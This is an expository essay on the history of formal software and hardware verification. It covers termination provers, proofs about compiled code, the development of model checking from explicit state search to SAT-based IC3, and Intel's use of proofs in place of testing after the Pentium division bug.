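| Specifications of neat mathematical tasks | A specification covering enemy weapons and decoys that nobody could know in advance | No |
| Practical methods mainly for programs that do one thing at a time | Many computers working together to strict deadlines | Yes |
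| One proof that allowed for hardware failure, under very unrealistic assumptions | Software that works with part of its equipment destroyed | Only if somebody can state which failures to expect |
| Large proofs that nobody reads except their author | A proof too large for people to read | Yes, if a proof assistant checks every step |

The row about specifications matters most. Parnas wrote that without a specification, a formal proof would be meaningless even if size were no problem, and that any specification people wrote might be wrong or incomplete. Faster computers and better provers do not help anyone predict what an enemy's decoys will look like.

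He ended the essay by calling it "inconceivable" that anyone could convincingly prove the correctness of "even a small portion" of the SDI software. Taken literally, this goes further than his evidence. He had just said that people could verify small programs that had mathematical specifications, and a battle-management system would surely contain some, such as routines for sorting a list of targets. He may have meant portions that were small only by SDI's standards, since he noted that SDI's planners would call a 500-line program small even though verifiers would call it large.

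The prediction about proofs is Undecided, because the United States never built the shield Reagan asked for, so there has been no software to verify. In a separate forecast, Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this. That forecast held to its deadline in 2005, although projects can also go unbuilt for political and financial reasons. Wordyard (2007), a blog, judged that the missile defences America did build had a record of failures that would not have surprised Parnas. One of its examples, the military's fear that a huge radar on a converted oil rig would not survive the trip from Hawaii to the Aleutians, was not a software problem.

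### From the halting problem to "don't know"

Some people argue that verification is hopeless because the halting problem, proved undecidable in 1936, means that no tool can decide correctness for every program. David Crocker of Escher Technologies, a British maker of verification tools, reports that people have told him several times that the halting problem "proves that you can't prove software is correct" (Crocker 2019, in *Fetzer*).

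A verification method can be useful without working on every program, so the lack of a fully general method doesn't mean that verification must fail. Similarly, no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation, but some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 32, are easy to solve.

Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko put this into practice with Terminator, the Microsoft tool that checked whether device drivers finish their work. It looks for ranking arguments, quantities that keep falling and cannot fall forever, as r does in the division program when y is greater than 0. Many loops have no single simple quantity of this kind:

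```
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
    either   x := x − 1
    or       y := y − 1
             x := any whole number
```

The program may choose either branch on each pass. The second branch can raise x to a million, so x does not always fall. The first branch does not change y, so y does not always fall either. No weighted sum of x and y always falls, because the second branch can increase x by any amount.

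Podelski and Rybalchenko proved in 2004 that a proof that a program stops can use several measures together, provided that at least one of them falls between each arrival at the top of the loop and every later arrival. In the example, if only the first branch runs between two arrivals, x falls. If the second branch runs even once, y falls, because nothing in the loop ever raises y. So x and y together prove that the loop always stops.

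Checking single passes isn't enough to prove that a loop ends. Suppose a loop has the same test, but one branch subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y, and the other does the reverse. Every pass lowers either x or y. But if both start at 2 and the branches keep alternating, the values go to 1 and 3, then back to 2 and 2, so neither is lower after two passes and the loop never ends.

Checking every stretch is enough because of Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics. If a program passed the check and still ran forever, each pair of arrivals at the loop could be labelled with a measure that is lower at the later one. By the theorem, some infinite series of arrivals would have the same label on every pair. That measure would then fall forever, which is impossible for a whole number with a lower limit.

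The tool builds its list of measures by trial:

1. It starts with an empty list.
2. It searches for a stretch of the run over which no measure on the list falls.
3. If it finds one, a solver looks for a new measure, usually a simple sum of variables, that falls over this stretch and has a lower limit. The tool adds it to the list and goes back to step 2.
4. If no such stretch remains, the list proves that the program stops on every input.

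Sometimes the solver finds no measure in step 3. The program may run forever, or the measure it needs may be too complicated for the solver. The tool can then return "don't know", and it can also run out of time or memory during the search. Because it may stop without a result, it does not conflict with Turing's theorem.

A tool that answered "don't know" to every question would also be consistent with the theorem, so theory cannot settle whether a termination prover is useful. People had to find out by running one on real code. Such tools did handle simple systems code of tens of thousands of lines, but they proved only that the code finishes, not that its answer is right. The argument from the halting problem, in the version Crocker heard, has failed, because every program that somebody has proved correct is a counterexample, starting with Hoare's five lines.

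### Proofs about compiled code

Terminator analysed source code, the text that programmers write. Computers run the machine code that a compiler makes from it, and a compiler can introduce errors. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, doubted that ordinary formal methods would ever reach machine code in practice. He argued this in *Verification Techniques*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *The Design and Verification of a Cryptographic Security Architecture* (2000). An updated version came out as a book in 2004.

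Gutmann listed researchers' attempts to extend a proof down to machine code. One used a version of C without loops, function calls or pointers. Another, in 1988, covered part of the instruction set of the Intel 8080, a chip from 1974. He wrote that all of them either required a leap of faith between the verified code and the real system or worked only on an artificially restricted system. He concluded that verification down to that level was "unlikely to be practical". He also wrote that checking a program against its specification automatically during compilation, as others had suggested, "can't be done using any known technology".

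He also cited a paper estimating that a highly trained specialist produced 2 to 6 lines of verified code a day, and that the world had about 200 such specialists. Even if all of them had worked 250 days a year at the top rate, they would have verified only 300,000 lines a year. He added that a typical project changes by about 25 percent between the completion of its requirements and its first release, and that a single change could force verifiers to restart a proof.

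Gutmann's pessimism about verifying machine code applied to the traditional methods. He claims in his thesis that his own approach, which aimed at automatic checks and evidence that an average user could understand, does extend to running code.

In *A cold shower for a cold shower*, Chichigin checked some of the chapter's references and found them weak. Gutmann's evidence that the Boyer–Moore theorem prover was slow and hard to use came from 1985. People had used its successor, ACL2, in 1995 to verify the division of decimal numbers on an AMD processor, and it had been publicly available since 1996. Gutmann also cited the software researcher Michael Jackson as saying that people had promoted formal methods as a panacea. But in the passage Chichigin found, Jackson was writing about proposed panaceas in general, and his latest example was object-oriented programming. This makes the survey a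 less reliable guide to the state of the art in 2000, but it doesn't show that the claim about compiled code was wrong.

Chichigin answered that claim by naming several techniques, including proof-carrying code and concolic testing. In proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer checks before running it. George Necula and Peter Lee demonstrated this in 1996, so some technology for proving things about machine code existed when Gutmann wrote. But it dealt with limited safety properties, such as whether a program touches memory it shouldn't, while Gutmann was discussing whole specifications. Concolic testing runs a program on carefully chosen inputs, which doesn't prove the program correct.

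Later work answers him more directly. Paulson's 2018 memoir of a pioneer of hardware verification at Cambridge, *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)*, mentions that Gordon's students went on to work on the verified translation of source code into machine code. One of those students, Magnus Myreen, published a proof about the compiled code of seL4 with Thomas Sewell and Gerwin Klein in 2013. Their tools turned the machine code into mathematical functions using a formal model of the ARM processor, and did the same for the C source using a formal model of C. Automatic solvers then proved, piece by piece, that the two agreed. Together with the existing proof about the source code, this connected the specification to the machine code, so nobody had to trust the compiler, which was ordinary GCC.

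Gutmann's remark about known technology was close to the truth in 2000 for whole specifications and ordinary compilers. His forecast that such proofs were unlikely to be practical has failed. Some of the restrictions he complained about remained, because the kernel's programmers kept to a subset of C and the proof left out hand-written assembly code. But their C had loops, function calls and pointers, and people could use the kernel.

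## Why was model checking expected to fail on real systems, and what changed?

Some researchers who doubted that people could prove large programs correct by hand were experts in such proofs. Edmund Clarke finished a thesis on Hoare's logic at Cornell in 1976. In his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking*, a 2008 collection, he recalled being "quite skeptical about the scalability of hand constructed proofs" for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, Clarke's student Allen Emerson described 15-page papers that proved half a page of program correct.

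In 1981 Clarke and Emerson, at Harvard, proposed having a computer search every state of a finite system instead. Joseph Sifakis and his student Jean-Pierre Queille had the same idea independently in Grenoble. The name "model checking" comes from logic, where a model of a formula is a structure in which the formula is true. The checker determines whether the system is a model of its specification.

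### Two processes and a printer

Suppose two processes share a printer. Each is idle (I), waiting (W) or printing (P), so "WP" means process 1 is waiting while process 2 prints. An idle process may start waiting at any time. A waiting process may start printing if the other isn't printing, and a printing process becomes idle when it finishes. Exactly one process changes state at each step.

The specification has two parts, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture, wrote in temporal logic. This is a logic with symbols for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "on every run" (A), and Amir Pnueli had proposed it for concurrent programs in 1977. Adapted to the printer, the two formulas are:

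- AG ¬(P1 ∧ P2): the processes never print at the same time.
- AG (W1 ⇒ AF P1): whenever process 1 is waiting, it will eventually print.

To check the first formula, the tool starts with both processes idle and collects every state that one more step can reach.

| Round | New states |
|---|---|
| Start | II |
| 1 | WI, IW |
| 2 | PI, WW, IP |
| 3 | PW, WP |
| 4 | none |

The search found eight of the nine combinations, and PP is not among them. A run can go on forever but can visit only these eight states, so the first formula holds on every run.

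The tool checks the second formula by working backwards. It first marks PI and PW, the states in which process 1 is printing. Then it marks any state whose possible next states are all marked, because process 1 is certain to print from there too, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. Here it finds none, because WI can lead to WW, WW can lead to WP, and WP leads back to WI. The formula is false, and the tool returns a run that violates it: II, WI, WW, WP, WI, WW, WP and so on. In this run, process 2 prints before process 1 every time, even though process 1 started waiting first.

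A programmer might fix this by recording which process came first when both are waiting. That splits WW into WW₁, where process 1 is next, and WW₂, where process 2 is next. When the tool runs again, it marks WW₁ (which can lead only to PW), then WI, then WP, then WW₂. Those are all the states in which process 1 is waiting, so the formula now holds.

With model checking, nobody had to find an invariant, and a failed check produced a description of the bug, called a counterexample. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the value of counterexamples, and said that some people use model checkers only to get them. The earliest tools did not print them; Michael Browne, one of Clarke's students, added the feature in 1984. The first implementation, written by a Harvard undergraduate, had a bug that Clarke and Emerson discovered while demonstrating it to Gregor Bochmann. Bochmann had been searching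 the states of communication protocols exhaustively since the late 1970s, but verification researchers had largely ignored his work.

### How fast the states multiply

The running time of the original 1981 algorithm grew with the square of the number of states, and Clarke doubted that it could have handled even 1,000. His next tool, EMC, took time proportional to the number of states and handled between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, at about 100 a second. The table shows how long EMC would take at that speed for processes with five states each, if memory were unlimited.

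| Processes | Combined states | Time at 100 states a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 27 hours |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 30,000 years |

A computer a million times faster would check the system in the last row in 11 days, but adding nine processes would cancel the gain. Emerson's example was a banking network of 100 cash machines with ten states each, which has 10¹⁰⁰ combined states.

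Data causes the same trouble as processes, since a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ states. Clarke and Kurshan (1996) wrote in *Computer-aided verification* that a program storing 250 bits has more states than the universe has particles. By the common estimate of 10⁸⁰ particles, they slightly exaggerated, since it takes 266 bits, but nine 32-bit numbers are enough to store that many.

Clarke and colleagues explained that no algorithm can avoid state explosion in the worst case unless P equals PSPACE. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE is the class it can solve with memory bounded in the same way, however long it takes. Almost all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger. Designers also want to know that a protocol works for any number of processors, not just four or five, but in 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter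 Kozen showed that this question is undecidable in general.

Neither result shows that the circuits and protocols engineers design are hard, and in the 1980s nobody knew whether they were.

### Who doubted the method

Most of the evidence that people expected model checking to fail comes from the people who made it work. In the 2009 lecture, Emerson described the early reaction as confusion and disinterest, and said that many "felt it could not possibly work well in practice". He did not name any of them. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that the birth of the field had been painful at times, because theoreticians found the idea trivial and system builders found it too theoretical. He said that researchers in formal methods, who were used to verifying tricky programs of fewer than 50 lines with pen and paper, were even less receptive.

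Robert Kurshan, who developed a rival approach at Bell Labs, wrote in his chapter of the 2008 collection that colleagues had also viewed his work with "jaundiced suspicion". He said the suspicion eased after 1983, when he found two bugs in AT&T's implementation of X.25, a standard communication protocol.

These three accounts agree, but they are recollections by people on the winning side, written 20 years or more after the events. Those people may remember more resistance than they met. None of the accounts quotes anything a sceptic had published.

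Clarke's memory of his own doubts is more convincing because it doesn't flatter him. Some results in his thesis implied that a machine could decide a limited kind of correctness for finite systems. The idea occurred to him at the time, but he "thought it would not be practical" and dropped it for several years.

Papers from nearer the time show that researchers worried about computing time. Known methods for Pnueli's version of temporal logic took time exponential in the length of the formula. In 1985 Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli argued that this was acceptable because the formulas people want to check are short, which suggests that not everyone agreed. In *Pragmatics of model checking* (1999), Cleaveland reported that worries about inefficiency had held back tools for this logic until recently. He also judged that model checking in general had had only a modest practical impact until the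 early 1990s, and that engineers had paid it serious attention only in the previous five years. He mainly blamed state explosion, but also "pedagogical and cultural reasons". Clarke and Kurshan themselves admitted in 1996 that the early promise of efficiency had been "at best elusive".

The obstacle is well documented, but the prediction Emerson attributed to "many" has no known author, date or exact wording, so its grade is Undecided. If anyone did say flatly that model checking would never work in practice, they had been shown to be wrong by 1992.

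The founders of model checking also made a prediction, writing in their 1981 paper that practical tools "could be developed in the near future". They were partly right. Within a few years, EMC had found previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs, but those designs were small, and tools for industrial-size designs took about a decade.

### Storing sets of states as formulas

The first large advance was to stop listing the states one by one and use binary decision diagrams (BDDs) instead. A BDD is a kind of flowchart for a formula over true/false variables. It tests the variables in a fixed order, and each result leads to another test or to a final answer. Paths that need the same remaining tests share them. In 1986 Randal Bryant published efficient algorithms for working with BDDs.

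A table showing whether each 20-bit string contains an odd number of 1s has 1,048,576 rows. A binary decision diagram for the same question has only 39 tests, one for the first bit and two for each of the other 19. Each later bit needs one test for strings that have had an odd number of 1s so far and one for the rest, because nothing else about the earlier bits matters.

The order of the variables can greatly affect the diagram's size. To check whether two 20-bit numbers a and b are equal, a diagram that compares them bit by bit (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on) needs 60 tests. A diagram that reads all of a before any of b needs 3,145,725, because it needs a separate path for every possible value of a. For some formulas, no order works well. Researchers have proved that when a circuit multiplies two n-bit numbers, the diagram for the middle bit of the result grows exponentially with n whatever the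 order.

In the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student of Clarke's at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a model checker could use the diagrams to represent whole sets of states. The formula "x = 0", with x a single bit, describes half of all the states of a system, however many other variables there are. His method, symbolic model checking, goes through the same search as in the printer example but handles each set in one piece:

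1. The tool turns the starting states into one diagram and the permitted steps into another, which relates the variables before a step to the variables after it.
2. It combines the two to get a diagram of every state that one more step can reach, and adds those states to the set.
3. It repeats this until the set stops growing. That is easy to detect, because with a fixed order of variables each set has exactly one reduced diagram.

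The time and memory needed now depend on the size of the diagrams instead of the number of states. Jerry Burch, Clarke, McMillan, David Dill and L. J. Hwang published the method in 1990 in "Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond", and other researchers later refined it to handle more than 10¹²⁰ states. Several other groups had independently found similar uses for the diagrams.

Emerson warned in his chapter of Grumberg and Veith that tools cannot handle every system with, say, 10⁹⁰ states, because there are far more such systems than short representations. Six true/false variables give 64 states and 2⁶⁴ different sets of states, and most sets over a large number of variables have no short description. Symbolic model checking worked because people design circuits with a lot of regularity, which the diagrams can represent compactly. Clarke and Kurshan acknowledged that a symbolic form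 is not guaranteed to be smaller than a plain list.

### Errors in a standard and in a chip

In the summer of 1992, Clarke's group tried McMillan's tool, SMV, on Futurebus+, an IEEE standard for connecting a computer's processors and memory. Each processor keeps its own copies of data from the shared memory, and the standard's cache coherence protocol must stop processors from using outdated copies. The protocol's designers had been working on it since 1988 and had checked it only by informal methods.

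The group wrote a precise model of the protocol, and SMV found several errors and potential errors. According to Clarke, this was the first time an automatic verification tool had found errors in an IEEE standard. The designers had not planted the errors as a test, and experts had missed them for four years, so this is better evidence for model checking than a demonstration on a textbook circuit. It does not show whether the boards that manufacturers built from the protocol were correct.

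In a sidebar to Clarke and Kurshan's article, Masahiro Fujita described a fault in a Fujitsu communications chip with about 111,000 logic gates. In field tests, the chip duplicated some data and lost other data, starting several seconds after power-up. It ran at 156 million cycles a second, so engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of millions of cycles to reproduce the fault, and then search the output for it.

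The chip was too big for SMV as well. Ben Chen, a Fujitsu engineer who knew formal verification, began with the part everyone suspected, a buffer that passes data on in the order it arrives. He checked many of its properties and found nothing wrong. Eventually he concluded that all the major components were correct and that the fault must be in how they were connected. He then wrote a small model of the connections, leaving out all the clearly irrelevant hardware and making the data path as narrow as he could.

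SMV found the bug in this model in less than half an hour. The same address could appear twice in the buffer, so the chip sent some data twice and overwrote other data. The shortest path to the error took at least 50 clock cycles, and far longer in the full chip, with its wider data path.

SMV searched automatically, but Chen had to decide what it would search. He used his knowledge of the design to reduce more than 100,000 gates to a model small enough for SMV to handle, and if he had left out the faulty connection, SMV would have found nothing. The next advances automated part of this judgement.

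### Leaving out states that don't matter

BDDs suit hardware, where all the parts run on one clock. Software processes mostly run at their own pace, so a checker has to consider every order in which their steps might happen. If ten processes each take one step, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which pass through 1,024 states. But if the steps are independent, as when each process changes only its own variables, every order ends in the same state. The checker can then follow just one order, which has 11 states, unless the specification refers to the states in between.

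This is called partial-order reduction. The hard part is knowing, before exploring the other orders, that it is safe to ignore them. Antti Valmari, Patrice Godefroid and Doron Peled worked out slightly different rules for this in the early 1990s, and Gerard Holzmann built Peled's version into SPIN, a model checker for concurrent software. The reduction gains little when the processes constantly read and write the same variables, because then the order matters.

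Many systems also contain identical parts. If 20 processes with five states each are interchangeable, a model checker only needs to track how many are in each state, which reduces the 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations to 10,626. Emerson reported that this use of symmetry had let a model checker verify a resource controller with 150 identical processes and about 10⁴⁷ states in a few tens of minutes.

Abstraction goes further by merging states that differ in ways that probably don't affect the property. For example, a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow and also stores the number of waiting cars, from 0 to 99, has 300 states. Every step changes the colour and may change the count. The property to check is that the light always turns red again.

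1. The tool begins with a crude version of the system that has just two states, "red" and "not red". Since green leads to yellow, "not red" can be followed by "not red".
2. It checks the property on this version, and the check fails, because the light could apparently stay in "not red" forever.
3. It tries to replay that run on the real system. This is impossible, since yellow always leads to red, so the counterexample is spurious.
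4. It uses the spurious run to see which distinction was missing, splits "not red" into green and yellow, and checks again. This time the property holds.

The final version has three states instead of 300, and the tool never had to examine the cars. The result also applies to the real light because of a theorem that Clarke, Orna Grumberg and David Long proved in the early 1990s. A merged system can do everything the original can and possibly more, so a property that holds on all runs of the merged system also holds on all runs of the original. If step 3 had succeeded, the tool would have found a real bug.

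Clarke and four colleagues published this loop in 2000 as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and Microsoft later used it to check device drivers. The loop generalised a technique for circuits that Kurshan had developed at Bell Labs. Engineers there had tried his technique on part of a decoder chip for digital television, to find out whether the chip's internal buffers could overflow. That part had about 2,500 gates of control logic and 1,500 latches, which each store one bit.

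The user gave the tool a rough list of the components that probably mattered, and the tool corrected the list as it ran. After about 90 seconds it reported a run of 2,000 clock cycles that ended with the buffer overflowing. The engineers fixed the error, and the tool then proved that the buffer could never overflow. The proof required searching 2.5 million states, while the full design had an estimated 10³⁰.

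### Handing the search to SAT solvers

By the late 1990s BDDs had become the bottleneck for large circuits, because good variable orders were hard to find and sometimes did not exist. SAT solvers don't need such an order and were improving quickly, so in 1999 Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Clarke and Yunshan Zhu proposed bounded model checking. This method checks runs of a fixed number of steps, k, by giving a SAT solver a large formula that can be made true exactly when one of those runs breaks the specification.

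For the printer without a queue, the formula describes a run that starts in II, takes k allowed steps, can return from its last state to an earlier one, and keeps process 1 waiting throughout this loop. No assignment satisfies the formula for k = 1 or k = 2. For k = 3, the solver finds the run II, WI, WW, WP with a step back to WI, which is the same bug as before.

Clarke and colleagues described a circuit with 9,510 latches, and so up to 2⁹⁵¹⁰ states, whose formula had 4 million variables and 12 million clauses. Biere's tool found the circuit's shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. Clarke said in an interview that his group could find errors in many designs with 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.

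That number measures something different from the earlier 10¹²⁰. BDD-based tools covered all the reachable states, so they could prove a design correct. A bounded check that finds no errors only rules out errors within k steps. In principle, the tool could raise k beyond the distance to the farthest reachable state to prove correctness, but that distance is hard to calculate and can be extremely large.

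Suppose a 32-bit variable x starts at 0, increases by 2 at every step, and returns to 0 after its largest value. The specification is that x is never 7. A person can see that this is true because x is always even, but a plain bounded check would have to go through more than two billion different values before x repeats to be sure.

In 2011 Aaron Bradley published IC3, an algorithm that uses a SAT solver to search for the kind of reason a person would give for a property holding. For each number of steps i, it maintains a statement that is true of every state the system can reach within i steps, and perhaps of some others.

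1. The algorithm looks for a state that fits the latest statement and breaks the specification, such as x = 7.
2. It asks the solver whether a single step can lead there from any state that fits the statement before. If so, it examines that earlier state in the same way. A chain that leads all the way back to the start is a real counterexample.
3. If not, it asks which features of the bad state were enough to make it unreachable. For x = 7 it may find that the last binary digit is enough. It then adds "the last digit is 0" to the statement, which rules out two billion odd numbers at once.
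4. When two successive statements become identical, that statement is true at the start and every step preserves it. The specification is then proved for runs of any length.

The algorithm has found an invariant in step 4. A person had to find the invariant for Hoare's division program, but IC3 finds one automatically for finite systems, provided that a reasonably short invariant exists and the algorithm comes across it. Each of its solver queries covers only a single step, so its formulas stay much smaller than those of a bounded check. As recently as 2024, rIC3, a tool built mainly on Bradley's algorithm, won the bit-level track of the Hardware Model Checking Competition.

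### Where explosion still binds

The worst-case theorem still holds. Each of these techniques made a class of systems tractable by exploiting regular state sets, independent steps, identical parts, irrelevant details, shallow bugs or short invariants. Engineers can't always tell in advance which of these features a new design will have. The techniques can also be hard to combine. The natural ways of combining symmetry with BDDs turned out to be infeasible in principle, so researchers had to find a less direct one.

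A system's size is only a rough guide to whether it can be model checked. In 2008 Emerson wrote that model checkers could in some fashion handle hardware designs with a few hundred to a few thousand state variables, and he called a whole microprocessor with 100,000 a grand challenge. The same year, Sifakis put the limit for software at systems of medium complexity, "perhaps a program of around 10,000 lines". Clarke cautioned that a program's size doesn't always match its complexity. Mostly sequential code can be checked at ten times that length, while a short program with many interacting processes may be out of reach. Both estimates predate IC3, so they are a better guide to which systems are hard to check than to how large a system today's tools can handle.

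Software is harder to model check than hardware, and better solvers only partly help. It is less regular, creates data structures of unpredictable size as it runs, and often uses recursion, in which a routine calls itself. A tool can extract an exact finite model from a circuit description almost mechanically, but for a program, somebody first has to define precisely what the programming language means and then find an abstraction small enough to search. Sifakis said that nobody knew how to build a faithful model of software running on particular hardware, where timing and energy matter.

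The obvious solution is to check the components separately and combine the results, as Maurer had suggested for program proofs in 1979. But a component usually works only if the others behave as expected. The printer queue, for instance, guarantees process 1 its turn only if process 2 eventually stops printing. The verifier has to state the assumptions under which each component works and check that the other components satisfy them. Sifakis wrote in the 2009 lecture that this approach had not met the field's initial expectations, because finding the assumptions can take as much effort as checking the whole system at once. He expected progress only for particular kinds of system and property, and thought any fully general theory would be intractable.

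## How did formal verification become routine in chip design?

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia who was working with the reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor made errors in division. Three Pentium machines got 1/824633702441 wrong, while his older computer got it right. Intel's engineers had found the fault months earlier and quietly corrected the design. At first Intel replaced faulty Pentiums only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. It dropped this condition on 20 December, eight days after IBM announced that it would stop shipping Pentium computers. Intel's 1994 annual report put the cost of replacing and writing off the chips at $475 million before tax.

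Intel has concentrated on verifying arithmetic circuits ever since, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) by Intel engineers Bar Kama and Kaivola.

### Five missing entries

The Pentium's division method is a loop, and like Hoare's division program it depends on an invariant. At each step the chip has a partial remainder p and a divisor d, and it looks up the next digit of the quotient (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) in a table. It then subtracts that digit times d from p and multiplies the result by 4 to get the next p. The invariant is that p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3.

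| p/d before the step | Digit from the table | After subtracting | After multiplying by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 (correct) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 (entry missing) | 2.5 | 10 |

In the second row p/d has left the permitted range, and no later digit can repair the answer.

The table had 2,048 entries, and five of them held 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a script that had left out entries while loading the table into the design. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) describes reading the table off the chip with a microscope and finding 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries lay along a boundary that someone had miscalculated, so he thinks the error was mathematical.

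Random divisions hit a bad entry about once in nine billion tries. Intel's simulation of a complete processor in the late 2000s ran at two or three clock cycles a second. At that speed, nine billion divisions would take one computer about a century, even at one division per cycle. A proof that each step preserves the invariant must cover every remainder and divisor that can occur, so it would have failed at the five bad entries.

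Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, gave a different account, in which engineers shrank the table shortly before release and had a proof that this was safe. The proof was wrong, but the testers trusted it and did not test the change thoroughly. If he is right, this is an example of the Titanic effect that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had warned about. But Shirriff points out that the previous processor, from which the table supposedly came, had no such table, and that the faulty Pentium still had unused rows that engineers could have removed to save space.

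### One run for every input

Intel's main tool was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables such as a and b instead of the particular 0s and 1s that an ordinary simulator uses. Each gate combines its inputs into a formula.

Suppose a circuit should output input a when a control signal s is 1, and input b when s is 0. The designer mistakenly builds "(s and a) or b". One symbolic run produces that formula, and comparing it with the specification shows that the two differ only when s is 1, a is 0 and b is 1. An ordinary simulator might have to try all eight combinations of inputs to find this one.

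An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A symbolic simulator can cover them all in one run by using 160 variables, one for each input bit, if the resulting formulas stay small enough to store. Intel stored the formulas as binary decision diagrams and used two techniques to limit their size.

One technique is to give the value X, meaning "unknown", to every signal that should not matter. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown signal cannot change the result, but with inputs 1 and X it outputs X. If the final result contains no X and matches the specification, it is correct whatever the rest of the chip is doing. Unknowns cannot cause a faulty circuit to pass, although too many of them can make a proof fail.

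The other technique is to split the problem. Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2001), in *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*, divided floating-point addition into several hundred cases according to the difference between the two numbers' exponents. Multiplication needed a different split, because decision diagrams for a whole multiplier grow exponentially. Schubert (2003), in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, describes how Intel proved it in stages:

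1. Symbolic simulation showed that the circuit forms the right partial products, the intermediate numbers that it adds up to get the answer.
2. A separate simulation started from the partial products and showed that the circuit adds and rounds them correctly.
3. Engineers used a theorem prover to translate both results from statements about bits into statements about numbers, and to show that together they give the correctly rounded product that the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires.

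Kaivola and Kohatsu also combined human-guided theorem proving with automatic checks of the low-level steps to verify the Pentium 4's division unit (*Proof Engineering in the Large*).

### From a research project to the main check

Over four processor designs, Intel went from proving a few circuits correct to relying on proofs. In the table, a datapath is the circuitry that carries and transforms data, while control logic directs it. The execution cluster is the part of the processor that does the calculations.

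| Processor | What Intel verified | How it used the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro | Floating-point datapaths | A one-off research project |
| Pentium 4 | Arithmetic datapaths, and critical properties elsewhere | An addition to full testing |
| Core 2 | Almost all datapaths in the execution cluster | A partial replacement for testing |
| Core i7 | Datapaths, control logic and stored state in the execution cluster | The main check before manufacture |

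The verifiers found 18 critical bugs in the Pentium 4 before Intel made the first chips, and experts on the project thought testing would probably have missed them. One was a rounding error in multiplication. Another could freeze the processor through a 21-cycle interaction between circuits that different people had designed. Schubert reported that by 2003 nobody had found a design error in any area his team had verified.

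Other companies also found proofs useful. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, Russinoff proved the square-root instruction of AMD's K5 processor correct. His analysis led AMD to change the instruction's microcode, the built-in programming that carries out a processor's more complicated instructions.

### The Core i7 project

Intel took the boldest step with the Core i7, when it entirely dropped coverage-driven testing of the execution cluster and relied on proofs. Intel normally used such testing for every cluster. Engineers listed every interesting situation they could think of, then ran random inputs until they had reached nearly all of them. The results appear in Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*. Engineers still ran ordinary tests on early versions of the design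 and where the proofs were late.

The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple operations into which a processor breaks a program's instructions. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at a time, for about twenty person-years in total. The team was about the size of a normal testing team for a cluster, or slightly larger. They reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week, because the design kept changing. They also checked the assumptions behind their proofs automatically in simulations of the whole chip, and found many that needed correcting.

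Three bugs reached the manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before the processor was ready for sale.

| Bug | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|
| The cluster sent a wrong signal when it passed negative infinity directly to a store operation | The specification was incomplete and allowed any behaviour in this case |
| Two threads announced a change of mode at the same moment, and one thread's value overwrote the other's | Nobody had verified this logic before the design went to the factory |
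| Some invalid memory accesses raised the wrong kind of fault | The cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |

Tests of the full chip caught two more bugs before manufacture. One came from unfinished proof work. In the other, the circuit matched its specification, but both were wrong because they had inherited material from an earlier processor and lacked a change that the designers had intended. De Millo and colleagues had warned in 1979 about specifications that are not independent of the program.

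The execution cluster had the fewest bugs of any cluster in the manufactured chips. This is encouraging, but the comparison was not controlled. Kaivola and colleagues ran the project themselves and gave no figures for the other clusters, which do different jobs and may be harder to get right. Intel also had years of practice at verifying the execution cluster. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that dropping coverage-driven testing damaged the product.

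Kaivola and colleagues described the project's approach as "emphasizing the role of the human verifier over automation". Most microinstructions went through the simulator directly, but people had to write the specifications and split up the difficult operations. They also wrote an invariant with about 800 parts for the control logic. It was that long largely because the chip saves power by stopping the clocks of idle circuits, so verifiers could not assume that every circuit was up to date. The team found that the hardest skills were predicting the growth of decision diagrams and finding invariants, and called both "something of a black art".

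### Why chips suited the method

A mistake in a chip can be extremely expensive. Intel could not fix the Pentium's division error with a software update, because the microcode was built permanently into the chip. From the Pentium Pro onwards, Intel made some of the microcode changeable, which lowered the cost of certain mistakes, but it still could not rewire a chip after selling it.

Chips also had better specifications than most software. The IEEE standard had defined correct floating-point results since 1985, and each new Intel processor had to run programs written for the old ones, which kept the behavior those programs relied on stable. Verifiers could start from two volumes of manuals describing the instructions available to programmers. Intel's internal documentation was much worse. Jones and colleagues found it frequently incomplete or out of date, and verifiers sometimes had to infer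 a circuit's intended behavior from the circuit itself.

A circuit has a fixed number of parts, and many of its calculations finish after a fixed number of clock cycles, which suits symbolic simulation especially well. John Harrison of Intel added in his 2006 talk *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic* that hardware designs are more modular than most software, and that more of the proof work can be automated.

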